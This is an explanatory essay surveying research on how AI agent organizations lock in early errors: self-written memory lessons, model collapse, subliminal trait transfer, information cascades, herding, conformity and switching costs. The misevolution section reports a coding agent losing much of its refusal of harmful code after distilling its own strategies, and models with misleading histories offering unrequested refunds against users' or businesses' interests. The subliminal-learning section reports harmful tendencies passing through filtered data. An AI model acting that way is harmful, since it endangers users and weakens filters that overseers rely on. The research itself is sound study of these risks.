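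Their own system, Hippo, compares eight attempts at the same task before it draws a lesson, and replaces old lessons that conflict with new ones. After 400 tasks it held 83 lessons, against 270 and 665 in the other two systems, and its success rates of 86 and 82 percent were more than 20 points higher than those of the other two. Success also depended heavily on how lessons were revised. On WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, the agent succeeded 64.2 percent of the time without memory, 70.1 percent when it could only add lessons, and 72.9 percent when it could also delete them. When it could freely rewrite and merge old lessons, its success rate fell to 54.6 percent. This is a concern for anyone whose agents repeatedly summarise their own memory files, as those in the AI Village do.

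### Why deleting a rule may not be enough

Suppose an agent at the bicycle-parts company stores the rule "an unknown email address means a new customer". Other agents follow it and open second accounts for existing customers who have changed their email address. The orders go through, so the logs record them as successes. Eventually somebody notices the duplicate accounts and deletes the rule. A month later, an agent searching the logs for useful lessons sees that other agents always opened a new account for an unknown address, and writes the rule again.

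In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe "error reproduction", in which a faulty rule shapes what an agent does, a record of its actions goes into memory, and a later agent infers the same error from that record without ever seeing the rule. They distinguish this from ordinary reuse, where agents keep retrieving the faulty rule itself.

They split the risk into three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the records behind a new lesson include work done with a faulty rule in view, α the chance that a lesson drawn from such records is itself faulty, and η the chance that the faulty lesson then gets into memory. The chance of all three together is

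q × α × η.

With made-up values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, one new lesson in ten would be faulty and have this kind of ancestry. Deleting the original rule stops agents from retrieving it but doesn't change the old records. To lower q, the company would have to find the affected records, which requires knowing what each piece of work relied on. It could also lower η by checking new lessons before storing them. The formula describes a single lesson, and Wang and colleagues say it doesn't prove that errors multiply over time.

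The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, is to store records of agents' actions and their outcomes, but not the conclusions agents drew from them. For each new task, the agent either reads the most relevant records as they are or has a model turn them into guidance: a pattern to imitate, a general strategy, or a list of mistakes to avoid. It discards the guidance after the task. A selector learns from past results which of these four options tends to work on similar tasks, with a small penalty for those that need an extra call to the model.

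The researchers tested this on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments in a text-based world), each with Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B. After ten rounds of learning, Anti-Persistence had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations. Both exceptions used Gemma. On ALFWorld, a method that stores written reflections scored 98.0 percent against Anti-Persistence's 97.3, and on ScienceWorld, a memory that kept both records and rules scored 56.3 against 54.1. Both differences are small enough to be noise. Averaged over all nine combinations, Anti-Persistence succeeded 59.9 percent of the time, compared with 53.5 percent for a memory of records alone and 49.0 percent for rules alone. Adding rules to the records lowered the average success rate from 53.5 to 49.3 percent.

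A more direct test compared discarding the guidance with storing it for later tasks, keeping everything else the same. Discarding it did better in all four cases, by 28 points on ALFWorld and 12 on WebShop for Llama-4-Scout, but by only 3 and 7 points, respectively, for the more capable Qwen3-Coder-Next.

These results show that storing inferred rules can do harm, but they are weaker evidence that error reproduction is the reason. The researchers flagged a rule as faulty if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, rules that descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest difference was 55 points. This association doesn't establish that errors were passed on from rule to rule, because a good rule and its descendants would also be flagged if agents mostly retrieved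 them for hard tasks. The researchers hadn't rechecked these totals against the underlying logs, and didn't report how many rules were in each group.

Anti-Persistence alone wouldn't have saved the bicycle-parts company either. As long as the logs list duplicate accounts as successes, an agent that derives fresh guidance from them will reach the same bad conclusion every time. But the mistake is easier to fix, because once somebody corrects the logs, the next agent gets it right and nobody has to hunt for rules that earlier agents derived from the uncorrected version.

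### Trying to refute a lesson before storing it

An organization may still want to keep rules, since working everything out again each time means losing what it has understood. It can then be stricter about what it stores. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, treat every lesson as a hypothesis. The agent has to state when the lesson applies, what to do differently, what should happen as a result, and how to check. It then tries the lesson out temporarily on three sets of cases:

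- eight cases where the lesson ought to help
- sixteen cases chosen to break it, such as tasks that look similar but need something else
- sixteen old tasks that the agent already handles well.

A lesson enters memory only if it helps enough on the first set, rarely fails on the second and does almost no damage on the third. If a lesson is useful but too broad, the agent gets one chance to narrow it.

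In one run the system admitted 104 of 380 candidate lessons. Another 101 were useful enough to qualify but failed the other tests. On average, they broke down in 23 percent of the cases designed to refute them. An agent that stored every lesson that seemed to help would have admitted about as many of these as sound ones. Removing the refutation cases raised the share of harmful lessons among those admitted from 3.6 to 10.6 percent and lowered success on WebArena from 39.8 to 37.4 percent. When a language model's opinion replaced the tests instead, success was 36.7 percent. These comparisons are more informative than the paper's headline comparison with other systems, because many of those systems ran on different models.

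The method needs tasks with checkable results and many trial runs, because each lesson requires a comparison on 40 cases. Refutation tests can keep new errors out, but they can also make an error the organization has already adopted harder to correct, because the third set protects whatever the agent does well according to its current checks. If those checks expect records in format A, a lesson that says "use customer numbers" will appear harmful.

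### Useful lessons with harmful side effects

A lesson that proves useful to an agent can also change behavior that nobody thought to test. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word misevolution for cases where an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to harm. They had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B fix ordinary software bugs over three rounds and distil strategies from the work. Before this, the agent refused 99.4 percent of requests to write harmful code. With the strategies in its context and the model itself unchanged, it refused 54.4 percent, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

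In a second experiment, the researchers wrote histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. For example, a customer-service agent whose history showed that refunds had earned good ratings would offer a refund to a customer who hadn't asked for one. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did what had scored well before, at the expense of the user or the business, in more than 60 percent of the 40 cases. The researchers designed the histories to be misleading, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. The experiment does show that trained reasoning, which protected Qwen3 from its own wrong sums, doesn't generally protect models from a misleading history.

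A company that finds this kind of problem in a memory file can at least empty the file. Shao and colleagues also studied systems that retrain the model itself. In one of them, Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results. All the models they tested scored lower on safety benchmarks after this training. They repeated the training on two Qwen2.5 models, measured safety every ten steps, and saw a gradual decline over 200 steps.

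### Training: how variety disappears

Training a model on its own output can also make it gradually lose what it has learned. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) described how models lose quality when each is trained on the previous one's output. The reason is visible even in a model that learns a single quantity.

Say the quantity is how many days a delivery takes, and that real deliveries follow a bell curve with mean m₀ and variance v₀. The first model looks at n real deliveries and remembers only their mean and variance. It then makes up n deliveries from its own bell curve, the second model learns from those, and so on. The variance of a sample around its own mean is slightly too small on average, because the sample's mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. The shortfall is a factor of 1 − 1/n, so after t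 models the expected variance is

v₀(1 − 1/n)^t.

With n = 100, that leaves 37 percent of the variance after 100 models and less than 1 percent after 500. Unusually fast and slow deliveries disappear first. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the factor, but this keeps the variance constant only on average across many such chains. In a typical chain, the variance still shrinks towards zero.

The mean moves too. Each model's mean misses the previous one by a random amount with variance v/n, where v is the previous model's variance. Adding up these steps gives an expected squared distance from the original mean of

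v₀[1 − (1 − 1/n)^t].

This equals the variance that has disappeared. The models eventually put all their probability on one delivery time, typically about one original standard deviation from the true average. Which time they end up with depends mostly on chance early in the chain, when the samples still vary a lot. With n = 100, half of the expected squared drift happens in the first 69 models. The process is fully path-dependent, and nothing in the later data can reverse the drift, because those data come from the models.

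This assumes that each model is trained only on its predecessor's output. Suppose the developers instead keep all the data, starting with the real deliveries, and train each model on all of it. The newest batch is then only 1/t of the data at step t, and the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/(n·t²). The sum of 1/t² over all steps is π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total expected loss never exceeds about 1.64/n of the original variance. With n = 100 that is 1.6 percent, however long the chain gets. The real data become a tiny share of the total, but they and the early batches still limit how far it drifts.

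In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found the same contrast in small language models and other generative models. Quality declined when new data replaced the old and held up when data accumulated. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) go further in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*. They argue that the most alarming predictions rest on assumptions that don't match how developers work, such as throwing away real data. An AI organization can prevent drift from its starting point by keeping its original records and continuing to add results from outside. This doesn't correct errors that were in the data from the start. For example, if every early record identifies customers by email address, a model trained on the complete archive will still learn to identify them that way.

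### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer who reads training data before using it can still miss bad habits that the data will pass on. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything but the numbers and trained another copy of the original model on them. That copy became fonder of owls. In experiments with GPT-4.1 nano, preferences for several animals spread this way, and a harmful tendency could spread in the same way. The transfer generally failed when the two models came from different starting points.

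The reason lies in how models learn to imitate. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount δ, which gives it the trait. On any input, the teacher's output shifts by about Jδ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. If the student learns to match the teacher's output by reducing the squared error, its weights move in the direction JᵀJδ. To see whether this brings it closer to the teacher, multiply the two directions together:

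δ · JᵀJδ = |Jδ|².

Because a square can't be negative, a small step of imitation never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it closer, whatever the inputs are about. The argument doesn't hold if the student starts from different weights, because its J is then different.

If an organization's agents all run on one model and their logs help train that model's next version, filtering every mention of a bad habit out of the logs may not keep the next version from learning it. A developer could train a different base model on the logs, or test the new model's behaviour directly instead of relying on the filter.

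### When confidence goes round in a circle

The last loop runs between a model and its users. Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs. The paper defines lock-in as a belief becoming irreversible, which is stricter than the cost-based definition used here.

In their model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate the same unknown number. All of them make noisy measurements of their own in every round. The people also listen to the AI, and the AI listens to the people, but everyone treats what they hear as independent evidence. They discount it: the AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂. When confidence travels from the people to the AI and back, it is multiplied by

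(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this is less than 1, the echo fades and everybody eventually finds the right number. If it is more than 1, the echo grows exponentially, while the evidence from real measurements grows by only a fixed amount each round. New measurements soon have almost no influence, and the group is stuck with an estimate that reflects its early errors. With 100 people and an AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

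The paper calls the result a false belief, but mathematically "false" only means not exactly equal to the true number, so the group could be stuck very close to the truth. The model does show that the group can no longer correct itself, and that its confidence does not indicate how accurate it is.

The members in the model don't have to be people. Suppose 20 agents at the bicycle-parts company write weekly notes, another agent compiles them into a summary, and all 20 read the summary before writing their next notes. If the compiling agent gives each writer's confidence a weight of 0.3, and each writer gives the summary's confidence the same weight, the product is 20 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.8, well above the threshold. The agents could avoid counting the same evidence twice only if the summary marked which claims came from new measurements and which came from the previous week's summary.

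Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 agents and a supposed expert, all running on GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents held opinions on controversial topics taken from an internet forum, and the expert's views were a summary of the agents' own. On one topic, the agents started in two camps, and after 200 rounds almost all of them held the same opinion. However, the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the expert, so the simulation doesn't show how much agents would trust it by default. Agents can also converge by copying each other directly, without an expert.

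The researchers looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with GPT models. The range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts. In other cases it grew over time, perhaps because people found more uses for the chatbot. A new release may also attract different users with different questions, which could cause a drop without a feedback loop.

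## How groups of agents converge on an early choice

An agent that joins a group late can usually see what other agents chose, but not why. A folder may show that nine scripts use format A without showing whether nine agents compared the formats or one did and eight copied its choice. If the next agent counts all nine as evidence and uses format A despite its own judgement, the agent after it will see ten scripts. This is a cascade, a run of choices in which each agent follows earlier ones and adds no independent judgement.

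### How careful choosers can all be wrong

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that cascades can form even when everyone reasons correctly. In its model, unlike in Arthur's, an option doesn't become more valuable as more people choose it, so earlier choices matter only as evidence about which option is better.

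Suppose agents at the bicycle-parts company choose one after another between formats A and B. B is better, but the agents start with no reason to favour either. Each agent runs a quick private trial that points to the better format 70 percent of the time. It can also see what earlier agents chose, but not their trial results.

1. The first agent follows its trial.
2. The second agent makes the same choice if its trial agrees with the first agent's choice. If not, the evidence is balanced and it flips a coin.
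3. If the first two agents chose differently, their trials disagreed and cancel out, so the third agent is in the same position as the first. If they chose the same format, the third agent follows them whatever its own trial shows.

Suppose the first two agents chose A and the third agent's trial favours B. That result cancels the first agent's trial, leaving only the second agent's choice as evidence. That choice favours A, but only weakly, because it may have come from a coin flip. After a first choice of A, the second agent picks A with probability 0.85 if A is better and 0.65 if B is better. The third agent should therefore think A is better with probability 0.85/(0.85 + 0.65), or 57 percent. The fourth agent knows that the third would have picked A whatever its trial showed, so it learns nothing from that choice, and it and all later agents face the same evidence as the third.

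With B the better format, the first two agents can end up in three ways:

| First two choices | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both B | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595 |
| Both A | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195 |
| One of each | 0.210 |

If they differ, the next two agents start afresh with the same probabilities. The share of cascades that settle on the wrong format is therefore

0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195) = 0.247,

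or about one in four. For trials with accuracy p, the share is (1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

Cascades also start quickly. The chance that none has begun after ten agents is 0.21⁵, or 0.04 percent. A group of a thousand agents therefore settles on the better format about 75 percent of the time, only 5 percentage points more often than one agent working alone. Nine agents that pooled their trial results and went with the majority would be right 90 percent of the time. The larger group does worse because no new information becomes public once a cascade starts, as the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) explains.

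The outcome depends on the order of the evidence as well as the amount. Four trials that favour B, B, A and A in that order lead everyone to choose B, while the order A, A, B and B leads everyone to choose A. The process is therefore path-dependent even in Page's strict sense.

But a cascade of a thousand agents rests on no more evidence than a cascade of two, so it is easy to break. If somebody publishes one more trial of the same quality that favours B, an agent whose own trial also favours B will pick B, and agents will go back to using their own results. Lecture notes from Ohio State University give fads for oat bran and red wine as examples of behaviour that a little public news can shift. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) points out that wrong cascades don't form if private evidence can be arbitrarily strong, because somebody eventually has strong enough evidence to leave.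 The company could also prevent wrong cascades by having each agent record its trial result along with its choice.

### Replaying the Music Lab with AI agents

The model describes ideal reasoners. Salganik, Dodds and Watts studied how people behave in the Music Lab, an online experiment published in 2006. Participants in separate "worlds" chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. In most worlds they could see how many earlier participants had downloaded each song, which made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict.

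Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with 168,480 AI agents. A model might have met the original songs in training, so the researchers generated 48 new ones and supplied only titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite genres. It picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran 17 worlds:

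- one independent world, where 1,440 agents saw no counts
- eight worlds of 720 agents each that saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, with the titles in random order
- eight worlds of 720 agents each that saw the same counts in a ranked list, with the most recommended songs at the top.

Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano. The other eight were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, three sizes of Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Next 80B.

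The independent world shows which songs a model's agents prefer when they can't see each other's choices. To measure how far another world departs from it, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p_w(i) log[p_w(i) / p_ind(i)],

where p_w(i) is song i's share of recommendations in that world and p_ind(i) is its share in the independent one. D is zero when all the shares match. If two songs split the recommendations evenly in the independent world and 90 to 10 in another, D is about 0.37.

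Seeing the counts changed what every model recommended. The divergence averaged about nine times that in the human data when titles were in random order, and four times when they were ranked. Since no song is the correct one to recommend, the divergence measures influence rather than error.

Divergence could also arise if the counts pushed every world in the same direction, so the researchers compared the worlds with each other. With ranked lists, a song's share differed between two worlds by an average of 2.4 percentage points, more than the average song's entire share of 2.1 percent. The difference between random halves of the independent world was below 0.3 points. Non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable as people, and reasoning models were on average modestly more unpredictable than people. With ranked lists, however, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were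 slightly more predictable than people.

The first 30 agents in each world had a lasting effect. Hashemi and colleagues compared how well a song's share in the independent world and its share among the first 30 agents predicted its popularity. The table shows the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

| Population | Independent share, random order | Independent share, ranked list | First 30, random order | First 30, ranked list |
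|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.557 | 0.316 | 0.723 |
| Reasoning models (average) | 0.738 | 0.689 | 0.878 | 0.882 |
| Non-reasoning models (average) | 0.487 | 0.336 | 0.866 | 0.932 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.815 | 0.823 | 0.889 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.118 | 0.792 | 0.998 |

Agents that run on one model tend to like the same songs anyway, so a high figure for the first 30 agents doesn't prove herding on its own. The gap between the two predictions is better evidence. The first 30 agents were the better predictor in 12 of 13 models with random order (all but GPT-5) and in all 13 with ranked lists. Among people, the first 30 were the better predictor only with ranked lists.

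### Whether popularity drifts back towards preference

A herd can correct itself if later choosers follow their own preferences strongly enough. To test this, Hashemi and colleagues split the recommendations in each world into an earlier and a later half, and compared the song rankings from each half with those in the independent world. In the human data, the later half was closer in 15 of 16 worlds. The rank correlation rose from 0.633 to 0.773 without ranked lists and from 0.575 to 0.660 with them. In the model data, the later half was closer in some worlds and further away in others, and the average change with ranked lists was near zero. Longer runs might still have produced a correction, and models such as GPT-5 had less to correct because their agents stayed fairly close to their independent preferences.

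More capable models herded less. With ranked lists, the correlation between divergence and a general index of model capability was −0.85. Reasoning models also diverged less than the others, but they scored higher on the index too, so the effect of reasoning is hard to separate from that of capability. Every reasoning log from DeepSeek-R1 included a reference to the songs' popularity, so reasoning did not make agents ignore the crowd. Making the models' output less random did not reduce divergence, but letting agents read the lyrics of twelve songs instead of four reduced it in all 13 models, by 37 percent on average.

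The comparison with people is loose. People listened to music, chose how many songs to sample and downloaded what they liked, whereas the agents read lyrics, sampled exactly four songs and made recommendations. People also tended to pick songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, but most of the models hardly did. Some of the human herding with ranked lists may therefore have been a preference for songs near the top. The comparison among models is more reliable, since all 13 had the same songs and tasks.

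An organization has its own measures of popularity, such as the number of scripts that import a tool. *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) describes a simpler experiment in which four older models chose contacts for new members of a network. Across more than a million decisions, the models favoured members who already had many connections.

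### Conventions, and how many agents it takes to change one

The agents in the song experiment gained nothing by agreeing. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses a naming game to study agents that are rewarded for agreeing. In each round, two agents are chosen at random from a group of 24, and each picks one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five rounds but isn't told that it belongs to a group.

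The researchers tested Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every agent in a group ran on the same model. Each group settled on one letter, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so within about 15 rounds per agent. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won more often than others, even with models that showed no preference on their first move. The bias came from how agents responded to experience. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama-3.1-70B picked M 50.8 percent of the time at first. Agents that played M against a partner's Q, then switched to Q against a partner's M, picked M next 84.8 percent of the time. Agents with the opposite history picked Q only 45.1 percent of the time, though the two rates would be equal if the letters were interchangeable. By the third round, the model already leaned towards M overall. A developer who tested single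 agents without any history would have missed this bias.

The researchers then tried to overturn settled conventions by adding committed agents, which always played the other letter. A committed group of 2 percent was sometimes enough, but in another case it took 67 percent, depending on the model and on whether the group had settled on the letter it tended to favour. Some Llama-3.1 groups abandoned a less favoured letter without any committed agents. The settings also varied somewhat between models, as the Llama-3-70B agents played in groups of 48 and remembered only three rounds.

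Experiments with people point to a threshold of around 25 percent. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes one in which researchers added bots to ten groups that had already agreed on a name, with the bots making up 15 to 35 percent of the participants. Because the 25 percent figure comes from experiments with people, it is no guide to how many dissenting agents an AI organization needs.

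Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may have recognized a coordination game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. Flint Ashery and colleagues answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that nothing in the training data indicates which letter should win. When asked, the models also responded as if they had a single partner. With one partner, the best strategy is to keep the first letter that works, but if every agent in a group did this, different pairs would get stuck on different letters. The reply makes a good case that the group's history affects the result, but it doesn't establish that agents would form conventions as readily in tasks that look less like a textbook game.

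Agents don't always coordinate when it would pay, either. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, had 50 agents based on GPT-5 predict how many of them would take part in an activity at a given price. An agent's payoff was

θ + βN − p,

where θ is what the activity is worth to that agent on its own, N is the number of others taking part, β is the value each of them adds, and p is the price. Economic theory predicts that the agents will all expect the same turnout and that this turnout will then occur. With six participants who value the activity at 1 to 6 points, a price of 4.4 and β = 0.5, the four with the highest values take part. The fourth-highest gains 3 + 1.5 − 4.4 = 0.1 points, while the next would lose 0.4.

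The agents didn't settle on the predicted turnout. They expected too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones, and their forecasts differed. Past rounds changed the forecasts, although in theory they are irrelevant. A record of steadily rising or falling turnout brought the agents' forecasts closer together, while an irregular one could drive them further apart. The same agents may therefore coordinate well or badly depending on which part of their history they see.

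### When a group stays with an option its members don't prefer

A group can also stay with an option that most of its members would reject if opinion were evenly divided. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) showed this in groups of 50 agents that each held one of two opinions. At each step, one agent with no memory of earlier steps saw the others' opinions and stated its own. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, from cats versus dogs to immigration policy.

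If m is the share of agents holding opinion A minus the share holding B, the chance that an agent picks A was close to

P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

Here β is how strongly agents follow the majority, unlike the β in the network game, and h is their own leaning towards A. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent facing an even split picks A 69 percent of the time. The group stops moving, on average, where

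m = tanh[β(m + h)].

For these values, the equation has a stable solution with about 94 percent of the agents holding B. A group that starts with more than about 72 percent holding B tends to move there, and a group that starts with less moves to A. A large enough early majority can therefore keep the group on B even though its members lean towards A.

This can happen only if β is above 1 and h is smaller than

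√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

which is 0.27 for β = 2. More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs met this condition with Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent with a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30 percent with GPT-5 mini. In a finite group, chance would eventually bring opinion back, but the wait can be very long.

A group can keep an opinion after the agents that swayed it are gone. In one experiment, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50, and the group adopted their opinion. It kept that opinion after the researchers removed the added agents. But when the researchers added 225 agents that favoured fossil fuels over renewable energy, the group went back to favouring renewable energy as soon as the added agents left, because its own leaning was too strong for the other opinion to last.

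The researchers call the stuck groups misaligned, meaning only that they hold an opinion they wouldn't have reached from an even split. The prompt gave the agents no arguments or facts, just a list of what others thought. This may explain why De Marzo and colleagues found that more advanced models follow majorities more closely, while in the song experiment more capable models herded less. The song agents could read the lyrics, and some reasoned before answering. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by varying the information while keeping the models the same.

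### How early attention attracts more work

When agents divide up a large task, an early idea can take over without a vote if they keep working on it. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, recorded over 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents working on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks. They tracked each claim (any intermediate result) and all later work that built on or disputed it.

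In the model, the chance that an agent turns to a claim is proportional to x^b, where x is the amount of work the claim has already attracted. If two claims have attracted 6 and 3 pieces of work, an agent is equally likely to turn to either when b = 0, twice as likely to turn to the busier one when b = 1, and four times as likely when b = 2. The values of b that fit the data were above zero, and the preference for busier claims was stronger in larger groups. The busiest tenth of active agents did up to 34 percent of the work.

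The agents became worse at combining their work as the groups grew. A measure of how much they merged separate lines of work fell from 0.21 in small groups with little follow-up work to 0.07 in the largest bodies of work by 512 agents. On tasks with the most intense activity, 68 percent of runs failed. Success rates rose when agents were prompted to merge results after too many branches had accumulated.

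These patterns are compatible with path dependence but don't prove it. Agents may return to a claim because it is central to the task, and a hard task may cause both intense activity and failure. The song experiment is stronger evidence because it gave the same choices to separate groups. A similar test here would direct some early attention to randomly chosen claims and measure whether agents kept returning to them.

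### Resisting wrong peers without ignoring right ones

An agent that follows others can abandon a right answer or correct a wrong one. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared these effects in four small models: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, saw the answers of six simulated peers and answered again. The models abandoned 15.6 percent of their right answers when the peers disagreed with one another, and 62.9 percent when all six gave the same wrong answer. When all six peers gave the right answer, the effect was smaller, with the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rising from 32.7 to 51.5 percent.

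Part of that difference comes from how the groups were compared. In the mixed groups, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The right answer therefore already had the most support, so making the other three peers right as well could add less. Among unanimous groups alone, the gap is smaller, at 62.9 against 51.5 percent, and Qwen2.5-7B followed its peers almost every time whether they were right or wrong. Qu and colleagues also note that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder.

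Hussain and Nielbo (2026) found the opposite in a larger study, *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*. They told 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters that their peers all disagreed with them.

| Questions | Right answers lost to wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected by right peers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge, multiple choice) | 25.1% | 59.6% |
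| GPQA (difficult science, multiple choice) | 58.9% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 82.2% | 94.3% |

On all three sets, the models were easier to correct than to mislead, though whether this holds for a particular group of agents seems to depend on the models and the questions. The models yielded to their peers most often when they could not check an answer. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. Peers who sounded certain were less persuasive than those who simply stated an answer. On MMLU, peers who added a one-line reason were slightly more persuasive, even though the reason supported a wrong answer.

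Hussain and Nielbo then tried five kinds of prompt meant to make models less conformist, all of which required an immediate answer. Any prompt that made models really more resistant to wrong peers also made them less open to right ones. On MMLU, for example, asking the model to reflect helped it keep 7.9 percentage points more of its right answers, but lowered the share of corrections it accepted by 15.3 points. Such a prompt improves accuracy overall only if an agent is right when its peers are wrong at least twice as often as it is wrong when they are right. One prompt, written specifically to avoid this trade-off, asked the model to judge an answer on its merits, but it did no better.

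Adding a devil's advocate, a peer who proposed a different wrong answer, barely helped. Adding a peer who gave the right answer helped more, reducing the share of correct answers that models abandoned for the majority's on MMLU from 22.8 to 15.3 percent. But an organization can't count on having such a peer, because it would need to know the right answer already.

Working through the question before answering was the only approach that helped models both keep their right answers and accept corrections, and it did so only on subjects where they could derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics. On those subjects, the share of right answers they kept rose by 7.2 points, and the share of corrections they accepted rose by 9.6 points. Reasoning made no clear difference on subjects that depend on recall. The researchers divided the subjects into these two groups after seeing some of the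 results, but an independent rater who knew nothing about the study classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up a fact or using a tool would help in the same way, but they haven't tested this. At the bicycle-parts company, an agent that doubts format A could count how many customers changed their email address last year. It could then decide whether to agree with the nine earlier scripts based on customer data rather than the number of scripts.

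## How dependents raise the cost of changing a decision

Suppose the agent does count the address changes and finds that the bicycle-parts company should have chosen format B. Whether switching is worthwhile depends on how much trouble the mistake will cause from now on and how many dependents the company would have to repair.

### The day a correction stops paying

A small model with made-up figures compares the two amounts. Suppose the mistake costs the company L dollars a day, and the company will need its customer records for T days. Switching to B on day t costs a fixed amount F, for planning the change and converting the records, plus k for each day on which the agents have been adding dependents. The switch pays as long as

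L(T − t) > F + kt,

which holds until day

t* = (LT − F)/(L + k).

With L = 100, T = 365, F = 500 and k = 400, t* is 36,000/500, or 72. On day 72, keeping the mistake for the rest of the year and switching would each cost $29,300. From day 73 the company is locked in, though it still loses $100 a day. Before then, each day of delay lowers the gain from switching by $500, but only $100 of that is damage anyone could notice at the time.

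The amount k is the number of new dependents per day multiplied by the cost of repairing each one. If k = 400 means four new dependents a day at $100 each, AI agents could change both numbers:

| Case | New dependents a day | Repair cost of each | k | Switching pays until about day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | $100 | 400 | 72 |
| Repair is ten times cheaper | 4 | $10 | 40 | 257 |
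| Building is ten times faster | 40 | $100 | 4,000 | 9 |
| Both | 40 | $10 | 400 | 72 |

Faster building offsets the benefit of easier rewriting because it adds dependents sooner. If AI improves both tenfold, the company has as many days as before to correct its mistake, but by day 72 it has 2,880 dependents instead of 288.

The model assumes that the mistake does the same damage every day. If the new scripts also mixed up customers, and the daily loss grew by $1 each day, switching would save money until about day 175, because keeping format A would become more expensive too. The model also assumes that new work keeps building on the old choice and that each dependent needs its own repair. Research on software can test these last two assumptions.

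### Agents copy the code next to them

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that add to a program follow the choices already in it. They ran 5,625 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. In the main experiments, each agent had to add an endpoint (an address where a program answers requests) to a small task-management program. The researchers studied six choices with two acceptable options each, such as returning an ID as a number or as text, and their tests accepted either option.

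With no examples in the program, the agents made the same choices in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing endpoints did the opposite, the agents followed the existing code, again in 359 of 360 runs. The prompt had asked them to keep to the program's conventions, so they were partly following instructions. But the agents also copied the existing code in four open-source projects, where the prompt gave no guidance on the choice. All 945 working solutions that the researchers could classify handled errors the same way as the neighbouring code.

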